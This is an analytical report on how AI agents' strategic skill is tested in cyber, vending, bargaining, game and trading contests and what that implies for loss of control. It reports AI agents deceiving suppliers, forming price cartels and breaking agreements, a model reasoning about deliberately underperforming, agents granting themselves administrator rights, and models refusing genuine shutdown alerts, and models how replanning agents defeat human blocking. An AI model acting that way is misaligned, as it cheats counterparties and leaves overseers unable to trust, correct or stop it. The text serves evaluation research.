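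Newer tests of defensive agents show how much the choice of attacker matters. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a simulated contest in which a defender loses points for the damage an attacker causes. A defender called KEEP averaged −187 against the standard attacker, −1,116 against one called Wrecker, and −104 against a third. A leaderboard based only on the standard attacker would hide KEEP's weakness against Wrecker. Each attacker followed a fixed strategy, though, so the scores show how well KEEP handles different opponents, not whether it can adapt when one opponent changes.

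*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a similar design that varies the attacker's strategy, the layout of the network and the activity of ordinary users. This is a sensible way to test breadth within network defence. However, the defenders trained in a simulator on two million recorded steps with varied attackers and networks, and so much practice on one type of task is domain-specific tuning. Only five people did the same task, three against one attacker strategy and two against another, which is too few for a reliable human baseline.

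There is still little evidence that language models can adapt to a live opponent. Milner and colleagues cite CAIBench, a 2025 collection of more than 10,000 cyber tasks that includes attack-and-defence rounds. It found that security knowledge did not translate into ability at attack or defence. Results on the ranges show that models have improved greatly since then, but most of those gains came on networks with no active defence. The long runs in The Last Ones and Zero Energy show persistence, and the variety of CTF tasks shows breadth within computer security, but neither shows that a model can anticipate a defender's next move.

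Testers could measure how well an attacker adapts by running it on the same network against a defender that follows a fixed plan, then against the same defender when it can change its plan in response to the attacker's actions. The drop in the attacker's success rate would show how much the defender's responses hinder it. A second attacker whose success rate dropped less would be better at adapting, even if both attackers had succeeded in every run on the undefended network.

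## What do contests over money and resources measure?

An agent that runs a shop or negotiates a price has no list of legal moves, just like an agent attacking a network, but here the parties' goals partly overlap. If a seller values a bike at $40 and a buyer values it at $80, both gain from any price in between, and they compete only over who gains more. With three or more parties, two can also combine against another. An agent that earns money early can invest it and earn more, which makes final wealth harder to interpret than chips won in separate deals of cards.

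### How an early lead compounds

Suppose two agents each start with $500 and reinvest everything they earn. Agent A's business grows by 5% a week. Agent B is better, and its business grows by 6% a week, but a dishonest supplier takes $100 from it on the first day. After 20 weeks, A has 500 × 1.05²⁰, or about $1,327, and B has 400 × 1.06²⁰, or about $1,283. A tester who stopped at 20 weeks would rank the weaker agent first. B takes the lead at the end of week 24.

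Luck usually arrives every week, not just once. With *W* as wealth, μ as the average weekly growth on a logarithmic scale and ε as each week's luck, wealth after *T* weeks is

$$\ln W_T = \ln W_0 + \mu T + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

The contribution of skill grows in proportion to *T*, while the typical size of the accumulated luck grows only with √*T*, so longer contests separate agents better, though they may still not separate them well. If B suffers no early loss and weekly luck has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both agents, B is ahead of A after 52 weeks only about 69% of the time. If each agent's ln *W* is averaged over five runs, B's average is higher about 86% of the time.

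One lucky run can dominate an average of final dollar balances. For example, four runs that end with $5,000 and one that ends with $30,000 have an arithmetic mean of $10,000. Their geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms, is about $7,200.

### A year with one vending machine

The best-known test of this kind is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. In the paper that introduced it (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up.

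Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while sales vary with the season, the weather and the price. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even reliable ones can go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

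GPT-6 Astra leads that leaderboard with an average of $15,515 (±$1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (±$2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (±$1,181). Given these published ranges, the two Claude models are indistinguishable. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is convincing if the ranges are standard deviations between runs, but only suggestive if they are standard errors of the averages.

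According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average. This figure is an estimate, not a result that people achieved under the same conditions.

Compounding probably matters most early in the year. Once an agent can afford to keep its single machine full, extra money does little to raise sales, so a bad first month should cost less here than in a business that can grow without limit.

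The score may also depend on domain-specific tuning. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), Andon Labs' co-founder says he was surprised that Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7. He then learned from Anthropic's documentation that the company had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. That change is a plausible explanation for the drop, though nobody has isolated its effect. If it is the cause, some of Opus 4.7's balance reflected practice at business more than general planning.

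### Rivals at the same location

The suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 can respond to the agent, but no other seller competes for its customers. Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or make agreements, but each agent's score is still its own balance.

Inc. Russia describes a 2026 round with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one game, Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. It then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol complained to the simulated management, which accepts complaints but never acts on them.

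The incentives resemble those of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60, but once the others match that price, each makes only $19.20. Unlike in the solo test, a good strategist has to predict how soon the others will match its price and whether they will trust it afterwards.

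Press reports sometimes confuse the two versions. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents the $11,182 as earned in competition, but Opus 5 earned it alone.

The latest results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), allow a rough comparison. Each of the three new models played six solo runs, and then all three competed in four Arena games.

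| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol came first in both versions and won three of the four Arena games. With only four games, however, one of three equally good models would win at least three about a third of the time. The fall in earnings is also hard to attribute, because it combines the effect of sharing customers, which would happen even if the rivals never changed their prices, with the effect of rivals responding. Playing each model against machines with fixed price lists, and then against live rivals, would separate the two.

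### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs and Anthropic have also put agents in charge of real machines. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent was the owner, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had a notes tool, web search and a way to talk to customers. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the machine initially lost money, and staff talked the agent into steep discounts.

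A test at the Wall Street Journal's offices in December 2025 went worse. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A second agent was supposed to act as its chief executive.

An agent that runs a real shop faces real customers, who look for weaknesses in ways that simulated suppliers may not. But each shop is only a single run. Luna, an Andon Labs agent, has managed a San Francisco shop since spring 2026 with two human employees and $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might also have failed in that location with a rent of $7,500 a month, so the loss alone is weak evidence of the agent's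 ability.

Petersson's account of a Stockholm café has the same problem. Gemini ran the café first and once gave a customer a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 then took over and appeared to do better, but Gemini had managed the unusual weeks of launch publicity. Individual decisions can be more informative than financial results. When the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were best because the café had no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. An agent that learns only from what it already does will not discover a better strategy.

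Andon Labs now copies a real shop's history into a simulation and lets the agent continue from there, so that testers can repeat one decision many times. Petersson reports that a trial of this method with a radio station used 25 repetitions per model. Repetition lets testers estimate how often an agent fails at a decision that a real business would face only once, although the customers are simulated from the copying point on.

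### Bargaining and coalitions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better-controlled comparison of bargaining skill. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent with a $100 budget buy and sell personal belongings for them, with no human intervention after the start. The market ran four times in parallel, and in the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

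For items that sold at least twice across the runs, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by the participants who gave them.

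The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the stronger model bargained better. It is weaker evidence of strategic generality, because buying and selling second-hand goods is familiar and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The agents mostly had to find trades that benefited both sides.

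The board game Diplomacy tests coalition-building more directly. Seven players, each controlling a European power, move armies and fleets simultaneously, and an attack usually succeeds only with support from other units, often an ally's. In "full-press" games, players negotiate before each turn but can break their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a harness that lets any language model play without special training. The tested model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each tested model plays 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and each game ends by the game year 1925.

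Larger models scored higher on average, with o3 and Kimi K2 at the top. Fixing the seat and the opponents reduces luck, but the result then covers only play as France against one weak kind of opponent. A model that had learned to manipulate Devstral-Small could score well even if it couldn't hold together an alliance of stronger players. Between 6% and 14% of orders contained errors, so the scores partly measure how reliably a model writes valid orders. The tested models date from 2025 and the game is decades old, so the test is little evidence of how current models would form coalitions in an unfamiliar contest.

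### Familiar and unfamiliar tactics

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft varied the novelty of the opponent's tactics but kept the contest the same. They simulated a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued them at $4 each, while the buyer had $30 and valued them at $8 each. The agents negotiated for five turns, and the researchers counted a failure when either agent accepted a deal worse than walking away.

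The researchers had a language model write about 30,000 negotiation strategies, each based on one of 2,500 Wikipedia articles. Many articles had nothing to do with trade, and the resulting tactics were strange, such as appealing to an invented rule or an imaginary technical limit. Most people would dismiss them immediately. When buyers used these strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 negotiations between two GPT-5 agents without special strategies, neither side made a loss.

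The sellers resisted well-known tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer or appealing to authority. Huang and colleagues suggest that models have seen many examples of these in training but have no learned response to the strange ones, so they go along with the story. This is a reason to test agents against opponents who behave in unfamiliar ways, as well as under unfamiliar rules, because an agent can understand a market and still fail against a new kind of opponent.

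The buyer in the 1,000 negotiations had no special strategy, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of novelty from the effect of having any aggressive strategy. Zero losses in 1,000 attempts are also compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3%, which is higher than Gemini's rate with the strange tactics. A fair test would give the same buyer equally large sets of familiar and unfamiliar strategies and compare the loss rates.

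Counting only losses also misses bad bargains. If the seller accepts $4.10 a bean, the buyer can afford seven beans. The buyer gains $27.30 and the seller gains 70 cents, so the buyer takes 97.5% of the benefit, yet the deal does not count as a failure. Each side's average share of the benefit would be a more sensitive measure of skill.

### Live trading

Live trading tests avoid contamination because the prices they use do not exist yet when developers train the model. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models manage portfolios for 50 days in stock and prediction markets. Models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in the other, and models with high scores on the chatbot leaderboard LMArena did not reliably trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several harnesses and models on four assets and compared their results with simply buying the asset at the start and keeping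 it.

That baseline is essential because any agent that owns shares makes money in a rising market. But a live period provides only one market history. If ten models trade through the same 50 days, one unexpected event can decide the results of all the models that made similar bets, so the results are not ten independent tests. Rerunning a model on the same days would show how much its choices vary, but not how it would do in a different market.

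Even a very good trader would be hard to detect in 50 trading days. Suppose an agent beats the baseline by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 50 trading days, its expected advantage is about 1 point, with a standard deviation of nearly 7. The agent would finish ahead of the baseline about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with no advantage. *LiveTradeBench*'s finding that success did not carry over between markets may therefore reflect luck as well as specialised skill.

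A small trader also has little effect on prices, and other traders have no reason to study its habits. Live markets therefore test adaptation to changing conditions more than adaptation to a responsive opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues' market game for GENSTRAT, in which two firms compete repeatedly, comes closer to testing adaptation to a responsive opponent.

### Profit from planning and profit from cheating

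Vending-Bench 2 counts a dollar gained through a false promise the same as a dollar saved by finding a cheaper supplier. Petersson says that Andon Labs did not design the test to provoke misconduct, and that it began examining how agents earned their money after Claude Opus 4.6 formed price cartels. In the September 2026 round, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers but did not collude. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol, which won, kept goods it had not paid for.

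| Test | Main result | Treatment of deception and collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | Final bank balance | The proceeds count in full; Andon Labs describes the conduct separately |
| Project Vend | Profit or loss | No separate penalty in the accounts; customers also deceive the agent |
| Project Deal | Prices, deals and participants' ratings | No deduction from the price for a misleading claim |
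| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Game score | The rules of Diplomacy allow it |
| Microsoft's coffee market | Share of negotiations that end in a loss | The buyer's deception is part of the test |
| Live trading | Investment return | Little opportunity, because agents only choose what to hold |

In the round with Opus 5, Sol and Kimi K3, Opus broke 11 agreements with its rivals, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechFeed reports that Opus abandoned one agreement with Kimi and did not disclose this for a week, while Opus and Sol both undercut Kimi. But many of the agreements fixed prices, so breaking them could benefit customers. A more useful record than a count of violations would list false statements, price-fixing and unpaid bills separately, with the money each brought in.

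Agents do not seem to need dishonesty to succeed. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in describing the result that way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but the removal of its business training could explain both changes.

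Testers could measure how much cheating contributes to profit by running each model twice, once in the present simulation and once in a version where suppliers check rival quotes, unpaid bills lead to a loss of credit and the management fines cartels. If a model's balance barely fell in the second version, most of its profit would have come from sourcing, pricing and planning. A sharp fall would mean that the model had either depended on cheating or failed to adapt when cheating stopped being profitable, and the records of its decisions would help testers tell which.

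## What can these tests say about loss of control?

A high score in these tests can show that a model has some of the abilities it would need to resist human control, but not that it would use them that way or get the chance to. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's best performance and the model did not deliberately underperform.

### Why skill against opponents matters

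People respond when an AI system acts against them. If an agent that handles a company's payments starts diverting money, staff can cancel its passwords, call the bank or switch it off. Any of these steps would stop an agent that has only one plan, but an agent with strategic generality can anticipate them and try something else.

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose people block each attempt with probability *b*, and after a blocked attempt they shut the agent down for good with probability *d*. An agent that can always find another plan of the same quality eventually succeeds with probability

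$$P = \frac{1-b}{1-b(1-d)}$$

If people block 90% of attempts, an agent with a single plan succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that replans succeeds 53% of the time if *d* is 0.1, but only 18% of the time if *d* is 0.5. Strategic ability therefore adds the most danger where people are slow to shut a system down after the first warning.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people worried about AI catastrophes should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents. These are agents better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action, which includes predicting how people and organisations will behave, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adjusting plans. Such an agent would not have to be good at everything. If it could not solve a Rubik's Cube by hand, it could pay or persuade a person to do it. The author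 expects that AI agents will not pose existential risks before they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the ability to solve technical problems from strategic competence, which they define as the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first actions fail. This is close to strategic generality, but it doesn't require the contest to be unfamiliar. They treat strategic competence as one of five factors that determine how much an AI system could do on its own, along with its other capabilities, its autonomy, its access to the outside world and how long it keeps operating.

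### Objections to the argument

One reader of the LessWrong post imagined a small agent on a laptop, with dangerous goals but very little money, that would achieve little however good its judgement. The author replied that such an agent is not strategically superhuman in the intended sense, because the term refers to what an agent can do in its actual situation, with the resources it has. The reader accepted that a system with $10 billion and better strategy than people could do a fair amount of damage.

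This reply saves the argument, but it also means that no test score can show whether an agent has crossed the author's threshold. Testers remove differences in resources, as GENSTRAT does by having both models play both seats. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an agent's influence also depends on the authority people give it, which may grow after deployment. An agent that is mediocre at strategy but controls a bank's payments could be more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

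Another reader pointed out that people will have AI help too, so the best human groups will keep improving. Keeping them ahead of AI agents might be one way to solve the problem. The author agreed that this is possible in principle, but expects AI agents to be able to use most of the same aids, except for improvements to people themselves, such as brain–computer interfaces.

The author's reply assumes that a hostile agent can get those aids, but people can deny it computing power, bank accounts and legal standing. Human defenders have a different weakness if they rely on the same model as the agent they are trying to stop, because they may share its blind spots. Testers could study this by having an agent compete against skilled teams with and without AI help. GENSTRAT, AISI's cyber ranges and Vending-Bench all lack such an opponent.

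A third objection is that AI systems can cause great harm without any strategy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe "pure malfunctions", in which a system causes harm although its goals do not conflict with anyone's intentions. For example, a system that runs a power grid could make a mistake that spreads to other systems, without having to outwit anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a gradual route to loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

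These cases limit the argument but don't refute it. Strategic ability matters when a system works against attempts to correct it, but a low strategic score does not make a system safe to put in charge of a power grid. The severity of the outcome also matters. Stix and colleagues distinguish "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. A deviation may require no strategy, but to cause strict loss of control by overcoming human resistance, a system would have to keep defeating everyone who tried to stop it.

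### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, identify three conditions for loss of control:

- the system has capabilities that could undermine human control;
- it has a propensity to use them in that way;
- people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

They report that experts disagree widely, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others considering even human extinction a credible outcome.

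Tests of strategy are mainly relevant to the first condition. The table lists the capabilities Bengio and colleagues identify alongside the tests that come closest to measuring them.

| Capability | Closest tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Acting autonomously towards short- and long-term goals despite obstacles | AISI's cyber ranges, Vending-Bench 2 | Little or no active resistance |
| Deception | Werewolf, Diplomacy, Vending-Bench Arena | The targets are mostly other models, not people overseeing the agent |
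| Predicting people's beliefs and motives | Poker, Werewolf, negotiation | Little evidence about learning one opponent's habits |
| Persuasion | Project Deal, Diplomacy, Werewolf | Low stakes, and mostly other models to persuade |
| Evading oversight | Irregular's evasion tasks | Short tasks, not a long contest with a security team |
| Situational awareness, such as recognising a test | None directly | It can distort scores in all the other tests |
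| Making and maintaining copies of itself | None | Not part of any of these contests |

AI agents can now complete at least some long cyber tasks, although Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents reliably failed at longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra later took over a hardened network in runs with a median length of 42.6 hours, but nobody defended the network during the attack. Bengio and colleagues also say that loss of control would require several of these capabilities together, over long periods and in real environments, whereas most strategic tests measure one contest at a time.

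The third condition depends on the people who deploy a system. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are and what the AI system can access and is permitted to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that can rent cloud computers may use the same model, but only the agent has much opportunity to copy itself. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task, which deployers can do without knowing how good the system is at strategy.

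### Thresholds in codes and company policies

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, mentions strategic ability only as a possible source of risk. Its list of such sources includes "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", along with learning new tasks and evading human oversight. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers define their own tiers for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Strategic ability is therefore a factor for developers to consider when assessing loss of control, but the Code's list sets no level at which they must act.

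METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of AI companies. It gives examples of capabilities for which the policies set thresholds: helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously, and automating AI research. Strategic ability is not among them. Google DeepMind may come closest with its commitment, cited by Stix and colleagues, to assess abilities that could help a system undermine human control. Companies revise these policies often, so a newer one might include strategic ability.

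A threshold for strategic ability would be hard to set with existing scores, because ratings depend on the opponent pool. A usable threshold would need a fixed human standard, such as winning more than half of a set of new contests against AI-assisted expert teams, and would have to specify the harness and the length of each contest. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues write that different capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand. A model could therefore become dangerous through a combination of abilities while staying below the threshold for each one.

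### From card games to the outside world

A tester can infer a risk of loss of control from success at new card games only if several claims are true. Success at those games has to predict success at other games, then at cyber and resource contests, and then in the outside world. The system must also be inclined to act against people and have the opportunity to do so.

Even fairly strong links can add up to a weak chain. If *x* correlates with *y* and *y* correlates with *z*, the correlation between *x* and *z* can be anywhere in the range

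$$r_{xy}\,r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

With two correlations of 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1.00. Success at card games could therefore predict nothing about success in the outside world, even if each correlated at 0.7 with success at cyber contests. Raising the correlation between card games and cyber contests to 0.95 narrows the range to between 0.44 and 0.89.

The first link has the best support, because GENSTRAT's ranking correlated at 0.95 with average results in six other games, although all of them ran on the same software. The second link has much less support, because no published study seems to correlate the same models' scores across unfamiliar games, cyber contests and business simulations. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in GENSTRAT and the highest balance in Vending-Bench 2, and it succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range. But one model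 cannot show a correlation, and a newer, more capable model would probably do well on most tests.

Researchers could fill this gap by running one set of models through all three kinds of contest. With twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. With forty models, the interval would narrow to between 0.5 and 0.8. They would also have to account for general capability. If game and cyber scores correlated at 0.8 with each other, and each correlated at 0.85 with a test of general reasoning, the correlation left after controlling for reasoning would be only 0.28. In that case, a strategic test would add little to a reasoning test's prediction of cyber performance.

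Unlike an opponent in a card game, people trying to regain control of an AI system can change the rules, call for help, cut off its money or switch it off. The agent might also have to keep a plan going for months while people investigate it. Even near-perfect scores in a fixed game do not show whether an agent is more likely to cope badly with such opponents or to find weaknesses in human organisations that no card game contains.

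### What a low score can rule out

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain strategic ability, and models without the ability always fail the test. If the test elicits the ability in 90% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability that this model has it to 9%. If a poor harness elicits it in only 30% of them, a failure lowers the probability only to 41%. The same failure can therefore be strong or very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, depending on how well the test elicits it.

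According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. To do this, developers can adjust the prompt, tools, surrounding software and computing time, or train the model further. The elicitation should match both what likely misusers could do with the model and how its developer expects people to use it.

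Better elicitation does not fully solve the problem if a model underperforms on purpose. The Code's definition of deception covers cases where a model detects a test and does worse to evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might deliberately do badly so that people would deploy it. These experiments show that models can underperform when given a reason to, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

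Games offer some ways to look for deliberate underperformance. In a tournament, deliberate mistakes lower a model's rating just as genuine ones do, and if every model held back equally, the ranking would stay the same. Comparing a model's play with equilibrium play avoids this problem because the standard does not depend on the other models. Models that already play a solved game almost perfectly have little ability left to hide in that game. Underperformance is a greater concern in large games with no known equilibrium and in cyber contests.

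Testers could also have a model play the same deals twice, with only one prompt warning that a high score will bring restrictions. GENSTRAT compared levels of reasoning effort and could confirm only the largest difference, so detecting subtle underperformance would take many more pairs of results than it used. The model might also suspect a test under both prompts and hold back each time. Training the model to win can reveal hidden skill, but testers then have to work out whether the model already had the skill or learned it in training.

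### What a high score leaves open

Strategic tests tell a model to win, so a high score doesn't show whether it would seek power during an ordinary job. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured this more directly. The researchers put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them maintenance jobs, such as creating a user account that could only read certain log files. The models could do each job without extra powers, but they could also take them, for example by giving themselves unrestricted administrator rights. They define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the job requires.

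Each model did a sequence of ten jobs ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. Some instructions said the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and others said people would check for shortcuts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 jobs. People confirmed power-seeking in 40 of them, which is 1.4% of all jobs. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

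Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore accounts for about 22 of the 40 cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its behaviour to confusion, because it often started later jobs in the queue before receiving instructions for them. The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking overall. The judge initially found a rate of 2% with neither the threat nor the warning, and 1% with the threat alone.

To check the judge, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 further runs, and the judge flagged all of them. It can therefore recognise blatant cases, but it might miss subtle ones. People reviewed only some of the 2,749 jobs that the judge had cleared. If it missed power-seeking in 1% of all the cleared jobs, there would be about 27 more cases.

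The low rates also leave out refusals to stop. The testers sent models a security alert telling them to abandon the job. The alert included a code that also appeared in the models' original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues count these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

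The refusals had a plausible justification. The alert came as an ordinary user message, and Opus's stated reason was that somebody could have stolen the code. A model that obeyed every such message would be easy to sabotage. But the alerts in this experiment were genuine, and an operator who relies on such a message to stop an agent needs it to work. The refusals are better evidence that these messages are an unreliable way to stop an agent than that the model has a desire for power.

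Ability and propensity may also be connected. Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and in 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast misbehaved least, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to its giving up early on difficult jobs. The persistence that helps an agent complete a long cyber range might also give it more opportunities to misbehave.

An agent that seeks power in 1.4% of jobs would have a 76% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent jobs. Most instances might be minor, since unauthorised changes to the computer were the most common kind and concealment the rarest. The rates may not apply to newer models or other kinds of work, because the seven models tested were not the strongest available in late 2026 and all the jobs involved Linux administration. Agents also took unauthorised actions in several tests in 2026, which shows that such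 behaviour can occur outside experiments designed to measure it, but not how common it is.

### The wider evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply to real deployment.

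They conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious weaknesses. The term describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low.

| Property | Judgement of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
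| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Reward hacking means finding an unintended shortcut to a high score, and goal misgeneralisation means learning the wrong goal from training examples. The evidence is broadest for strategic deception, but Uuk and colleagues caution that models may have been repeating patterns in response to artificial prompts rather than deceiving people to reach a goal.

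The judgement on situational awareness seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues, who say that models now regularly recognise tests. The difference may partly come from what the studies measured. Uuk and colleagues say that studies of models' knowledge about themselves cannot easily separate self-knowledge from memorised text. They also found this judgement the most sensitive to scoring, and more generous ratings could reverse it. Testers would therefore be unwise to assume that models cannot recognise a strategic test.

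The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about models from late 2026. It focuses on systems that seek power and resist oversight, and leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results, but even these studies supported only a weak judgement.

Strategic generality is not one of the eight properties, although the review's definition of agency includes generality. Tests with newly generated games could improve the evidence by making it much harder for a model to succeed by recalling a solution. But Uuk and colleagues found that every study left doubt about whether its results apply to real deployment, and new games do little to reduce that doubt. Uuk and colleagues also suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic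 test of the most dangerous properties. A safer substitute would be a sealed simulation in which a skilled team with its own AI tools tries to stop the agent and can change the rules or shut it down.
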